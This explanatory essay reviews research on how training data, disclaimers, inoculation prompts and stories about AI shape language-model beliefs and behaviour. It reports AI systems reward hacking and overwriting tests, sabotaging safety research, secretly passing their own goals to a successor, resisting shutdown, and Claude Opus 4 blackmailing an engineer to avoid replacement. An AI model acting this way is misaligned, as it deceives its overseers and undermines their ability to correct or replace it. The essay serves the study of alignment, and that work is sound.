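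When the team asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily picked out the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. The original Llama model also rated most of the unlabelled documents as obviously synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Ahdritz and Kleiman found a similar gap for documents in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model fails to assess documents during training, or assesses them correctly and absorbs the claims anyway.

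One of the team's technical choices shows that a label can make a model bring up an implanted claim less often while hardly changing whether the model believes it. In the standard setup, every document began with a short tag that the team left out of the loss. When the documents lacked the tag, the model tended to bring up the claim in conversations that had little to do with it. With the tag, it did this much less, but believed the claim almost as strongly when asked.

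### Why pretending worked

Telling the model to pretend that a story was true gave a different result from telling it that a text was false. In the successful version, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which it answered based on the false story. A system prompt above each conversation gave the story, said it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed this prompt for the test, the model no longer showed the belief.

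They suggest that the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play and left its ordinary truthful behaviour unchanged. That may be right, but there may be a simpler explanation. The system prompt already contained the false story, so the model could predict most of each answer from the prompt. When a model can already predict the text, the loss is low and training changes the model little.

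This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false story and the belief formed anyway. But the disclaimer was in documents and the successful instruction was in chats, so the word "pretend" isn't the only difference between them. It would be useful to test a chat whose system prompt contains the false story and marks it as false, without asking the model to pretend.

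Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that training a model in a role does not reliably confine what it learns to that role, since the model kept much of the trained belief without the instruction to play an ordinary person. Their system prompt set a role but did not indicate which belief the replies would express, so the model could not infer the replies from the prompt and had to learn them. If this is why the belief persisted, an instruction only to play a character would protect an assistant much less than one that spelled out everything the character would say.

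Their experiment separates learning a text from adopting its outlook. The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well whether the training text presented them as the model's own replies or in another way. One model learned the worksheet examples most easily, yet they changed its answers the least. So changing how a text presents the words can make a model adopt less of their outlook, even when it learns to predict them just as well.

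### When a label has consequences

A warning helps a human reader who already knows what warnings are for. A model's training data also contains plenty of warnings, but the loss doesn't require the model to treat the paragraph after a warning as suspect.

In earlier experiments, models learned more from reliable sources, but the training data contained evidence of which sources were reliable. Slocum and colleagues found no such effect when they only made the people and institutions in their documents more or less credible, perhaps because their fine-tuning data contained no evidence that claims from the more credible-sounding institutions were correct more often. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

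*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses this by putting a special marker in front of hazardous sentences in biology texts and training a model on the result, leaving the marker itself out of the loss. This stage only teaches the model which kind of text follows the marker. A second stage, fine-tuning on example answers, then makes the marker affect the model's behaviour. For accounts of harm, this would mean labelling the posts and then training the assistant on how to answer questions about them.

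Outside the laboratory, the label may be separate from the text it applies to. Journals retract articles found to be wrong or fraudulent, but copies often stay online unchanged, with the retraction notice on another page. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, their explanations for it were often wrong.

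The models made only 28 false claims of retraction across 34,070 sound articles, because they answered "not retracted" almost every time rather than guessing at random. The parallel is loose, since this tests whether the models remember the label, not whether they believe the articles. Still, a forum post whose author warned people off a year later, in a different thread, would be in much the same position as a retracted article.

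Better warning labels may not solve the problem. For plausible claims, the longer and more specific disclaimer did no better than the short one. Developers can instead rewrite a harmful text to explain its risks, so that the model learns different sentences. They can also state an acceptable purpose for the harmful material, which seems to affect how far bad behaviour spreads to other subjects. For human readers, too, there is better evidence for changing a story than for putting a warning beside it.

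### Believing a claim and approving of an act

Suppose a developer puts "This post is misleading" above the sentence "Drinking made that winter bearable." The results for plausible claims suggest the model would still learn that drinking made the winter bearable. But the developer is mainly worried that the assistant will tell someone to have a drink.

A user who asks about baking a cake wants a good cake, so a model that believes 450°F is the right temperature will recommend it. With drinking, a model's advice can differ from its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues studied only beliefs about facts, and they list beliefs about what is right or good as a subject for later work.

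False beliefs can still produce endorsements. An assistant with good values might recommend a dangerous habit if it had learned that the habit was harmless. "Everyone drinks their way through January" is partly a claim about how common drinking is, and a model could learn it from documents in the same way as a baking temperature. Claims like these are often plausible, and disclaimers had the least effect on plausible claims. Researchers could test for this by asking a model how risky an act is as well as whether it recommends the act. If the model got the risk wrong, accurate information might be enough to correct its advice, but if it described the risk correctly and recommended the act anyway, the problem would be its attitude.

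Documents can also teach approval more directly. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents arguing that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. Reward hacking means exploiting such a flaw to get a high score instead of doing the task. After training, the model described reward hacking more favourably, maintained that view when challenged, and gave more favourable ratings to examples of its own reward hacking.

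These documents openly argued for approval and had no warnings, so they don't show what effect a disclaimer would have had. They also made a general case for a practice, while someone posting about a bad winter may only be describing what happened to them. The approval may also have been shallow. Jose and Stastny expected that a model that saw reward hacking as acceptable would not start misbehaving in other ways after learning to do it, but it misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated opinion of an act is therefore an incomplete guide to how training has changed the model, and a test for endorsement should also examine the model's advice and behavior.

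## Insecure code with and without a legitimate purpose

A programmer who gives a customer insecure code without mentioning the flaw is careless or dishonest, but a teacher who writes the same code to show students what to avoid is doing nothing wrong. Researchers have trained models on the same code in both settings. The setting strongly affected how some of the models later answered questions unrelated to programming.

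### The experiment and its control

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on conversations in which a user asked for help with an ordinary programming task and the assistant replied with insecure code and no warning. There were 6,000 examples, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

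The team then asked the models open questions on other subjects, such as how to make money quickly. GPT-4o praised Nazis in some answers and gave dangerous advice in others. Kowatek's news story *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code* reports that about 20% of answers were troubling. Betley and colleagues named this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, emergent misalignment. The training examples contained no opinions about Nazis, so the model must have drawn on something it had learned earlier.

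The team also trained models on two control sets.

| Training set | User's request | Assistant's reply | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming task | Insecure code, no warning | Common |
| Secure | The same tasks | Secure code | Almost none |
| Security class | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | Almost none |

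The security-class and insecure sets have identical replies and differ only in their requests, so the code alone can't explain the wider change. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original team's explanation that an assistant can supply insecure code without malicious intent when a user has asked for it for a good reason.

### The security-class models still learned the code

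Stating a purpose did not stop the models from learning to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that security-class models wrote insecure code on new programming tasks about as often as models trained on the insecure set.

This makes the result easier to reconcile with Enkhbayar's finding that warnings failed to stop a model from writing insecure code. Enkhbayar measured only the code, while Betley and colleagues also measured behavior on other subjects. Apparently, a model can still learn an act when context changes what it infers about the kind of speaker who performs it. Some researchers go further and argue that training selects a character for the assistant.

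This is only partly reassuring for accounts of harm. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on conversations in which users ask how to get through a bad winter and the assistant recommends drinking. In a second version, a playwright asks for bad advice that a character's friend could give, and the assistant writes the same words. If these examples worked like the insecure code, the playwright's request would keep the assistant from becoming reckless on other subjects, but the assistant might still recommend drinking to an ordinary user who asked about the winter. That would be an endorsement of drinking, even if the assistant behaved well otherwise.

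Another weakness of the comparison is that the insecure code was always the assistant's own reply, unlike a forum post in pretraining. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the post would therefore change the assistant less.

### How general the effect is

Other teams have reproduced emergent misalignment in large commercial models, but it is much less consistent in open ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result but found the effect in few of the open models it tested, which had from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Alignment declined more in models that were better aligned at the start. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four model families, including two large open models.

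*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two less successful replications. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. Dickson found misalignment rates well below 1%. Dickson's security-class models gave more misaligned answers than the original models, but fewer than those trained on the insecure set. The legitimate purpose may therefore reduce misalignment without eliminating it.

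*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same misalignment rate on the original questions can misbehave in different ways, and that rates also depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds. For example, a model that often praises dictators might never recommend self-harm. These rates therefore don't measure how often a model endorses self-harm or drug use.

### Permission in the training prompt

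If a legitimate request limits the damage, a developer could add one on purpose, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. The developer starts each training example with a line that asks for the unwanted behaviour or describes it as acceptable, then leaves the line out when people use the model.

They first tested it on a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths problems, written in capital letters. When the line "You always speak in Spanish" appeared above each training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" above the insecure-code examples. Without that line at test time, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but it still wrote insecure code. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced the technique at about the same time and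 found that it reduced unwanted behaviour in four fine-tuning settings without much loss of the intended skills.

The usual explanation is that the added line makes the bad reply less surprising. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures this with the difference

$$A = \log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the user's request, $s$ is the added line and $y$ is the reply. For example, suppose a reply has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.5 once the line is added. Its loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7, so $A$ is 3.9. Training then has less reason to make the model more malicious in general, because the line already accounts for most of the malice in the reply.

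This explanation is incomplete. A request for insecure code should make the code itself less surprising too, yet the security-class models still learned to write it. The exact wording also matters in ways that are hard to predict. In Tan and colleagues' tests, "You are evil" was much less effective than lines containing the word "malicious".

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested inoculation in reinforcement learning, using coding tasks from Anthropic's training. Models that learned to reward hack also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Adding a line to the training prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the models still hacked.

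Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in an open model. Their inoculated models, whose prompts permitted hacking during the training that taught it, learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. Training models earlier on synthetic documents in favour of hacking gave no such protection. On a scale where higher is worse, reward hackers trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with between 0.25 and 0.36 for ordinary reward hackers. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could not undo a link between hacking and misalignment that the model had formed in pretraining.

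Prohibiting a behavior may have the opposite effect of permitting it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling a model not to hack led to more misalignment if it learned to hack anyway, presumably because it was also disobeying an instruction. Jose could not reproduce this with fine-tuning (*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, 2026). The original finding is still a reason to be careful with warnings, because a notice that forbids something makes an assistant look worse if it produces it anyway.

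### When permission fails

Telling a model that bad behaviour is allowed can fail to prevent misalignment when the behaviour is subtle. Jose trained models on examples of cheating that looked like lazy but honest attempts at the task, with some code added to pass the tests. A line saying that reward hacking was desirable had little effect on the misalignment that mattered in his evaluations. A prompt adapted from the long instructions he had used to generate the examples did work. Jose thinks the short line didn't identify the behaviour precisely enough. A commenter on his post suggested that the long prompt may instead have made the model learn less of everything.

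Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no clear benefit from permission. They trained a small Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, one run each, and some of the highest misalignment rates came from runs with inoculation prompts. But reward hacking caused misalignment only inconsistently in their models, so there was less for inoculation to prevent.

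A more serious problem is that the misalignment may still be there but appear only with certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the security-class set and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a line about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same line, so the line alone wasn't responsible. In GPT-4o, though, the rate was only 0.3%.

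Inoculated models had the same weakness. After training under the "malicious, evil" line, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when its system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In one experiment, training a model on its own answers instead of another model's reduced the rate of misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In two Qwen models, the prompts that brought the behaviour back most strongly also produced internal activity more like that in the training context, even when the wording was different. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that checking for similar wording would miss some dangerous prompts.

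These results also raise doubts about why inoculation works. In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that putting even an arbitrary line above every training example can keep a learned trait from spreading. The model may just learn to show the trait when that line is present. Rewording the line from one example to the next weakened this effect but also made the unwanted trait more common.

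Part of the apparent benefit probably comes from the model tying the behaviour to its setting, but this can't explain everything. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo line that was about writing code but didn't mention errors, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. The requests in the security-class set also varied in wording and stated purpose, so the model could not rely on one fixed line. The meaning of the context therefore seems to matter too.

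The same thing can happen when a developer dilutes harmful examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a harmful ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. If accounts of harm work similarly, an assistant could pass a test made of neutral questions and still respond badly to a user who writes like someone on a self-harm forum. A test should therefore include messages in that style, where a bad answer could also do the most damage.

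### Harmful advice from ordinary-looking data

Emergent misalignment can arise without harmful training examples. Tan and colleagues produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for innocent-looking data with bad effects.

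The researchers chose eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm, acting distressed and resisting shutdown. For each, they searched for sets of about 150 questions and answers that read like normal training material but made a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, show the behaviour more often when trained on them. They found 6,575 such sets. One consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

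To test whether people could predict these effects, Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers a sample of 64 sets and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the data produced in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many sets produced several of the behaviours. With only 168 trials, the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower. A leading language model was right in 86% of trials, so the data contained clues that the researchers missed.

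A model's endorsement of self-harm therefore need not come from any account of harm. Removing every such account from the training data would not guarantee a safe assistant, even if experts read what remained. Ye and colleagues cite a similar case in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on business-skills data that turned out to make it less honest.

The experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, because the search was designed to find data that caused it. The increases were often modest, and some datasets did not have the same effect when the team trained on them again. All the datasets were synthetic and far smaller than those developers use, and the tests covered only single replies, not long conversations. When the team tried the datasets on five other models, 72% affected all five, as did 53% of those whose effects were hardest to predict. The largest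 of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

It is also unclear whether these models learned to approve of anything. Most of the sets increased more than one of the eight behaviours. Ye and colleagues think that resistance to shutdown often appeared because fine-tuning made the model more likely to engage with questions it would normally meet with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Some of the harmful advice could have the same cause. A small model may recommend self-harm because it has stopped refusing, without having learned to approve of self-harm from the new data.

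## Stories and reports about misbehaving AI

A model's training data also contains descriptions of AI systems, from novels about murderous computers to research papers about chatbots that cheat. Post-training teaches the model to reply as an AI assistant, so the model might use these descriptions as a guide to how an assistant behaves. Three sets of experiments have tested this. Much of the text they used, like many accounts of harm, describes bad behaviour without praising it.

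### Documents about an AI that games its tests

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of synthetic documents about Claude, one describing it as reward hacking whenever it can and the other as never reward hacking and putting the user's intentions first. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the topic alone could not explain a difference in results.

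The set in which Claude hacks was longer, at 149.9 million tokens compared with 92.3 million. Most of the effect appeared within the first 59 million tokens, so the extra length probably mattered little. But the longer set contained three more claims linking the pursuit of reward to hacking, which could have strengthened the effect from the start.

The team trained several base models on each set, then gave them tasks that invited cheating. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and a classifier checked whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. In a model labelled XL, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and fell to 3.5% after training on the others. In Claude Haiku, a smaller commercial model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first kind of training and fell to 2.9%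 after the second. One of the other models showed no rise, and another showed no fall.

Hu and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning. The XL model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5% of cases at first, and in 7.3% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks. After training on the opposite documents, the figure still rose to 2.2% although hacking became rarer, so here too, how often a model mentions something is a poor guide to whether it does it. Some of those documents presented obedience to the user as the best way to earn reward, which may be why the model mentioned reward more often.

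Post-training removed the worst effects. After simplified post-training that rewarded only the correct format, the Haiku model trained on the hacking documents tried in 0.09% of cases to overwrite the tests that graded its code, compared with 0.02% without the documents. More realistic post-training reduced that rate to about zero and eliminated nearly all of the increase in deception. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some could be due to chance. The benefit of the opposite documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after fine-tuning on example conversations.

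A test can also miss an effect that is present. In another experiment, all the models reasoned little about reward after fine-tuning. The team then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks that accepted cheating, and the models that had earlier trained on the hacking documents began to reason about reward much more often than the others.

These documents mostly described what Claude does, but some also presented reward hacking as the most efficient way to maximise reward, which is close to a recommendation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that description alone is enough. Hu and colleagues also put all the documents together at the end of pretraining, which made the claims far more prominent than they would be on the web.

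### Pretraining on more text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal conditions by pretraining their own 6.9-billion-parameter models. Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. One model had ordinary data. For another, the team removed text about AI and hostile non-human minds, which their filter found in 9.3% of the web data. The others had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

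To measure misalignment, the team wrote 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, including news articles, research papers and passages of science fiction. They generated none for the remaining 1,503, to see whether the documents' effects spread to those questions too.

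| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned answers before post-training | The same, on questions without matching documents | Misaligned answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra bad behaviour, in the second stage only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Extra good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

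The last column covers questions with matching documents, asked of models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Good examples lowered the misalignment rate by 36 percentage points, while bad examples throughout training raised it by only 6 points. The bad examples had no effect on questions without matching documents.

The ordinary model's 45% is hard to interpret. The team asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model favoured one position most strongly, so some of its misaligned answers may reflect confusion about the questions rather than a lesson learned from stories about bad AI. But the model that scored 67% must have learned something from the late documents about bad behaviour, because guessing cannot explain a score that high.

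The documents added late in training had a larger effect than the same kind of documents spread throughout, although there were only about a tenth as many. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

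If accounts of harm work the same way, a forum post would matter more near the end of pretraining than in the first trillion tokens. The Reddit-derived questions in Olmo 3's shorter second stage would then deserve more attention than their small share of the data would otherwise justify.

The effect of the good examples lasted through post-training, but this may require many examples. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations. Fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples erased the advantage. By contrast, Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents, many of them closely related to the test questions.

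Many of their good examples described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it, so the model learned about the temptation along with a reason to resist it. This may be why adding these examples worked better than removing text about AI. The examples also resemble the stories behind the Papageno effect.

### Science fiction as an explanation for blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a scenario set at a fictional company. Fortune (2025) reported that the model read emails showing that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

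In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had encouraged it, or safety training had failed to cover this kind of situation. They now think the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test the model worked alone and could send emails. They argue that, without relevant training, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story.

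Part of their evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, not the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude", though misbehaviour was still fairly common under the name Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had improved a character called Claude more than it had improved the model's idea of AI in general.

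The team then tried to change the model's expectations by generating stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with Haiku-sized models, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

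| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 behaves worse under another name | Measured, in the sabotage test |
| Constitution documents and positive stories reduce blackmail | Measured |
| The model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story | Inferred, partly from the effect of the name |
| The model learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour | Inferred, without an experiment that removed the fiction |

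Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" acquired its expectations from science fiction. The press was less cautious. Leistner (2026) opened *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* by reporting that Anthropic thought it had found the reason for the attempts in online fiction.

Training on good stories can reduce misbehaviour even if bad stories did not cause it. Kutasov and colleagues reduced it without any stories, by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The average rate of misbehaviour across blackmail and two similar tests fell from 22% to about 1%. This supports the idea that safety training had a gap, but it doesn't show what shaped the model's behaviour in situations that training didn't cover.

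A direct test would be to remove the suspected fiction and pretrain the model again. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to this with its filtered model, which gave fewer misaligned answers. But the filter also removed news and research about AI, so removing the fiction may not have caused the difference.

The two teams also had different results with positive fiction. Tice and colleagues found that general stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, worked much less well than documents about high-stakes choices. They suggest that too much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply the lesson to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues used more capable models, and many of their stories described the character's reasoning and feelings, but they are not sure which features of the stories mattered.

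Another of their experiments suggests that the reasons an assistant gives for declining affect what a model learns. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its values while declining, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant avoided the harmful act in both sets, so much of the difference must come from how it explained itself.

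### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tries to explain why stories would affect an assistant at all. In this theory, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and post-training then selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

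In this theory, each training example is a clue to what the assistant is like. A strict version treats training as Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds between two explanations. If $C$ is a careless adviser, $R$ is a responsible one, and the model trains on reply $y$ to request $x$, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid x, y)}{P(R \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid x, R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

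For example, suppose the odds that the assistant is careless start at 1 to 1,000. A user asks how to get through a hard winter, and the training reply is "Have a drink." If a careless adviser is 50 times as likely as a careful one to give that reply, the odds become 1 to 20. If the user is a playwright who has asked for bad advice, a careful adviser would give it too, so the odds hardly change. This is how the theory explains why a legitimate request limits emergent misalignment.

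Marks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model began to answer in German, though it had never seen an example. They also note that Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, which makes more sense if the assistant is partly built from human characters. And when the researchers began an answer for Claude Opus 4 with a reference to its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. That goal is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and Anthropic would have had no reason to train for it. But the opening strongly suggested a sinister secret, so the result shows that the model has learned the stereotype, not that it usually acts on it.

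Some of the features inside a language model that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human characters also make the assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers strengthen them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns for such traits form early in pretraining and persist through later training. This supports the claim that post-training builds on existing characters, though it doesn't show which texts produced them.

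Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the model might have its own aims and only play the assistant, which people illustrate as an alien monster, a shoggoth, wearing a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant but has no aims itself. In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to pursue a goal that none of them has, such as keeping a user engaged. If so, a chatbot could come to approve of a user's drinking because approval keeps the conversation going, even if no character it learned from liked drinking.

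They also report a result that the strict version cannot easily explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the coin landing on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time, while the base model usually treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. The assistant's preferences therefore affected the user's message, which the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

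The theory is also hard to refute. When an assistant makes a mistake no person would make, such as calling 9.11 larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is imitating a knowledgeable character but lacks the ability to do it well. That may be true, but the same explanation could fit almost any odd behaviour. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could make models less like characters, although they saw no sign of this during 2025. A commenter on the forum version, *The persona selection model*, singled this out as an especially important question. The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is already an incomplete account of current AI.

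In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied the theory by inserting short reflections, written in the first person by a well-behaved character, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Measured by length, half of these documents were harmful and half harmless. The resulting models followed the character's values better and resisted more attempts to make them misbehave. The gains shrank when the answers used in post-training did not match the character. Learning a character in pretraining therefore seems to matter most when later training connects it to the assistant.

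Unlike Tice and colleagues, they found that starting the reflections early gave better results on moral dilemmas than adding them near the end. The two teams used different texts and tests, so it is not yet clear when developers should add such material.

### From an AI's behaviour to a person's drinking

A document about Claude describes the character that post-training will select. A diary about drinking through a hard winter describes someone else, so under the strict version of the theory, training on it should add another person to those the model can portray and change the assistant very little.

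The behaviour also differs, because an assistant can cheat on a test or send a threatening email, as the AI in a story does, but it cannot get drunk. It could instead pick up the writer's attitude from the diary, or the habit of recommending a drink to others.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant can pick up traits from stories with only human characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful person gives good advice until someone insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After this training, the assistant gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user was rude and never when the user was polite. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

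A second experiment separated content from framing. The researchers wrote dialogues in which one person helps another with a spreadsheet or offers emotional support, then added narration that hinted at how the helper felt. In one version, the helper's fingers pause at the mention of a spreadsheet function. The helper gives good advice and never states a preference. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over emotional support 66% of the time after training on stories in which helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 43% after neutral narration, and 16% after stories in which helpers seemed to dislike them.

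An attitude can therefore pass from a human character to an assistant even if no character states it. Accounts of harm might pass on attitudes in this way, since a writer may show fondness for drinking without recommending it. However, a preference between two harmless tasks is much easier to change than an attitude that safety training specifically opposes. The sabotage experiment shows that such training can fail, but only under a particular trigger.

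When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal habits, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The gap was smaller when both groups were polite but one gave help and the other asked for it. The assistant then adopted the helpers' habit in about 30% of conversations and the askers' habit in about 20%.

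On a drug forum, the person describing a bad winter is often asking for help, and the assistant has more in common with the experienced member who replies. If the pattern holds for real forums, a friendly, knowledgeable reply that recommends a drink would influence the assistant more than the post it answers. A developer who looked only for disturbing personal accounts could miss such replies.

In preliminary runs for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AI systems did not affect the assistant significantly more than stories about people. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Grosse and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

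The persona selection model doesn't easily explain these findings, since a story about two people provides no direct evidence about who the assistant is. The researchers suggest instead that a language model learns what tends to follow a certain kind of situation and applies this wherever its internal state is similar enough. Its internal state may be similar when a human adviser is insulted and when an assistant is. The effect of Claude's name doesn't contradict this, because Kutasov and colleagues changed the name in the test and not in the training stories.

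Training on these stories was still very different from ordinary pretraining. In most of the experiments, the model learned to write the stories as its own replies to a user's request, which probably strengthened the effect, as it did for Wu and colleagues' first-person reactions. Simple triggered habits persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations, but particular characters had much less influence on a base model when the training mixture resembled pretraining data.

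Some texts, such as a news report about a chatbot that encouraged someone to harm themselves, are both accounts of harm and descriptions of how an AI assistant behaves. The reporter may condemn the chatbot, but the documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment changed a model's behaviour mainly by describing what Claude does. If such reports have a similar effect, the results of *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that adding examples of chatbots responding well would help more than deleting the reports.

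A developer could measure how much the AI label matters by writing a set of conversations about a hard winter in which an adviser recommends a drink, then making three versions that differ only in whether the adviser is a chatbot, a doctor or a stranger on a forum. The developer would train a copy of the same model on each version and compare how often each copy recommends drinking to an ordinary user. This would show whether an assistant learns more from an AI than from a person.

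## Rewriting harmful web pages before training

If a developer finds the post about drinking through a hard winter among collected web pages, they can remove it, mark it as harmful, or have a language model rewrite it. The examples below are invented, but the rewritten one follows the rules a research team gave its rewriting model.

| What the developer does | What the model then trains on |
|---|---|
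| Leaves the post alone | "Drinking made that winter bearable." |
| Removes it | Nothing |
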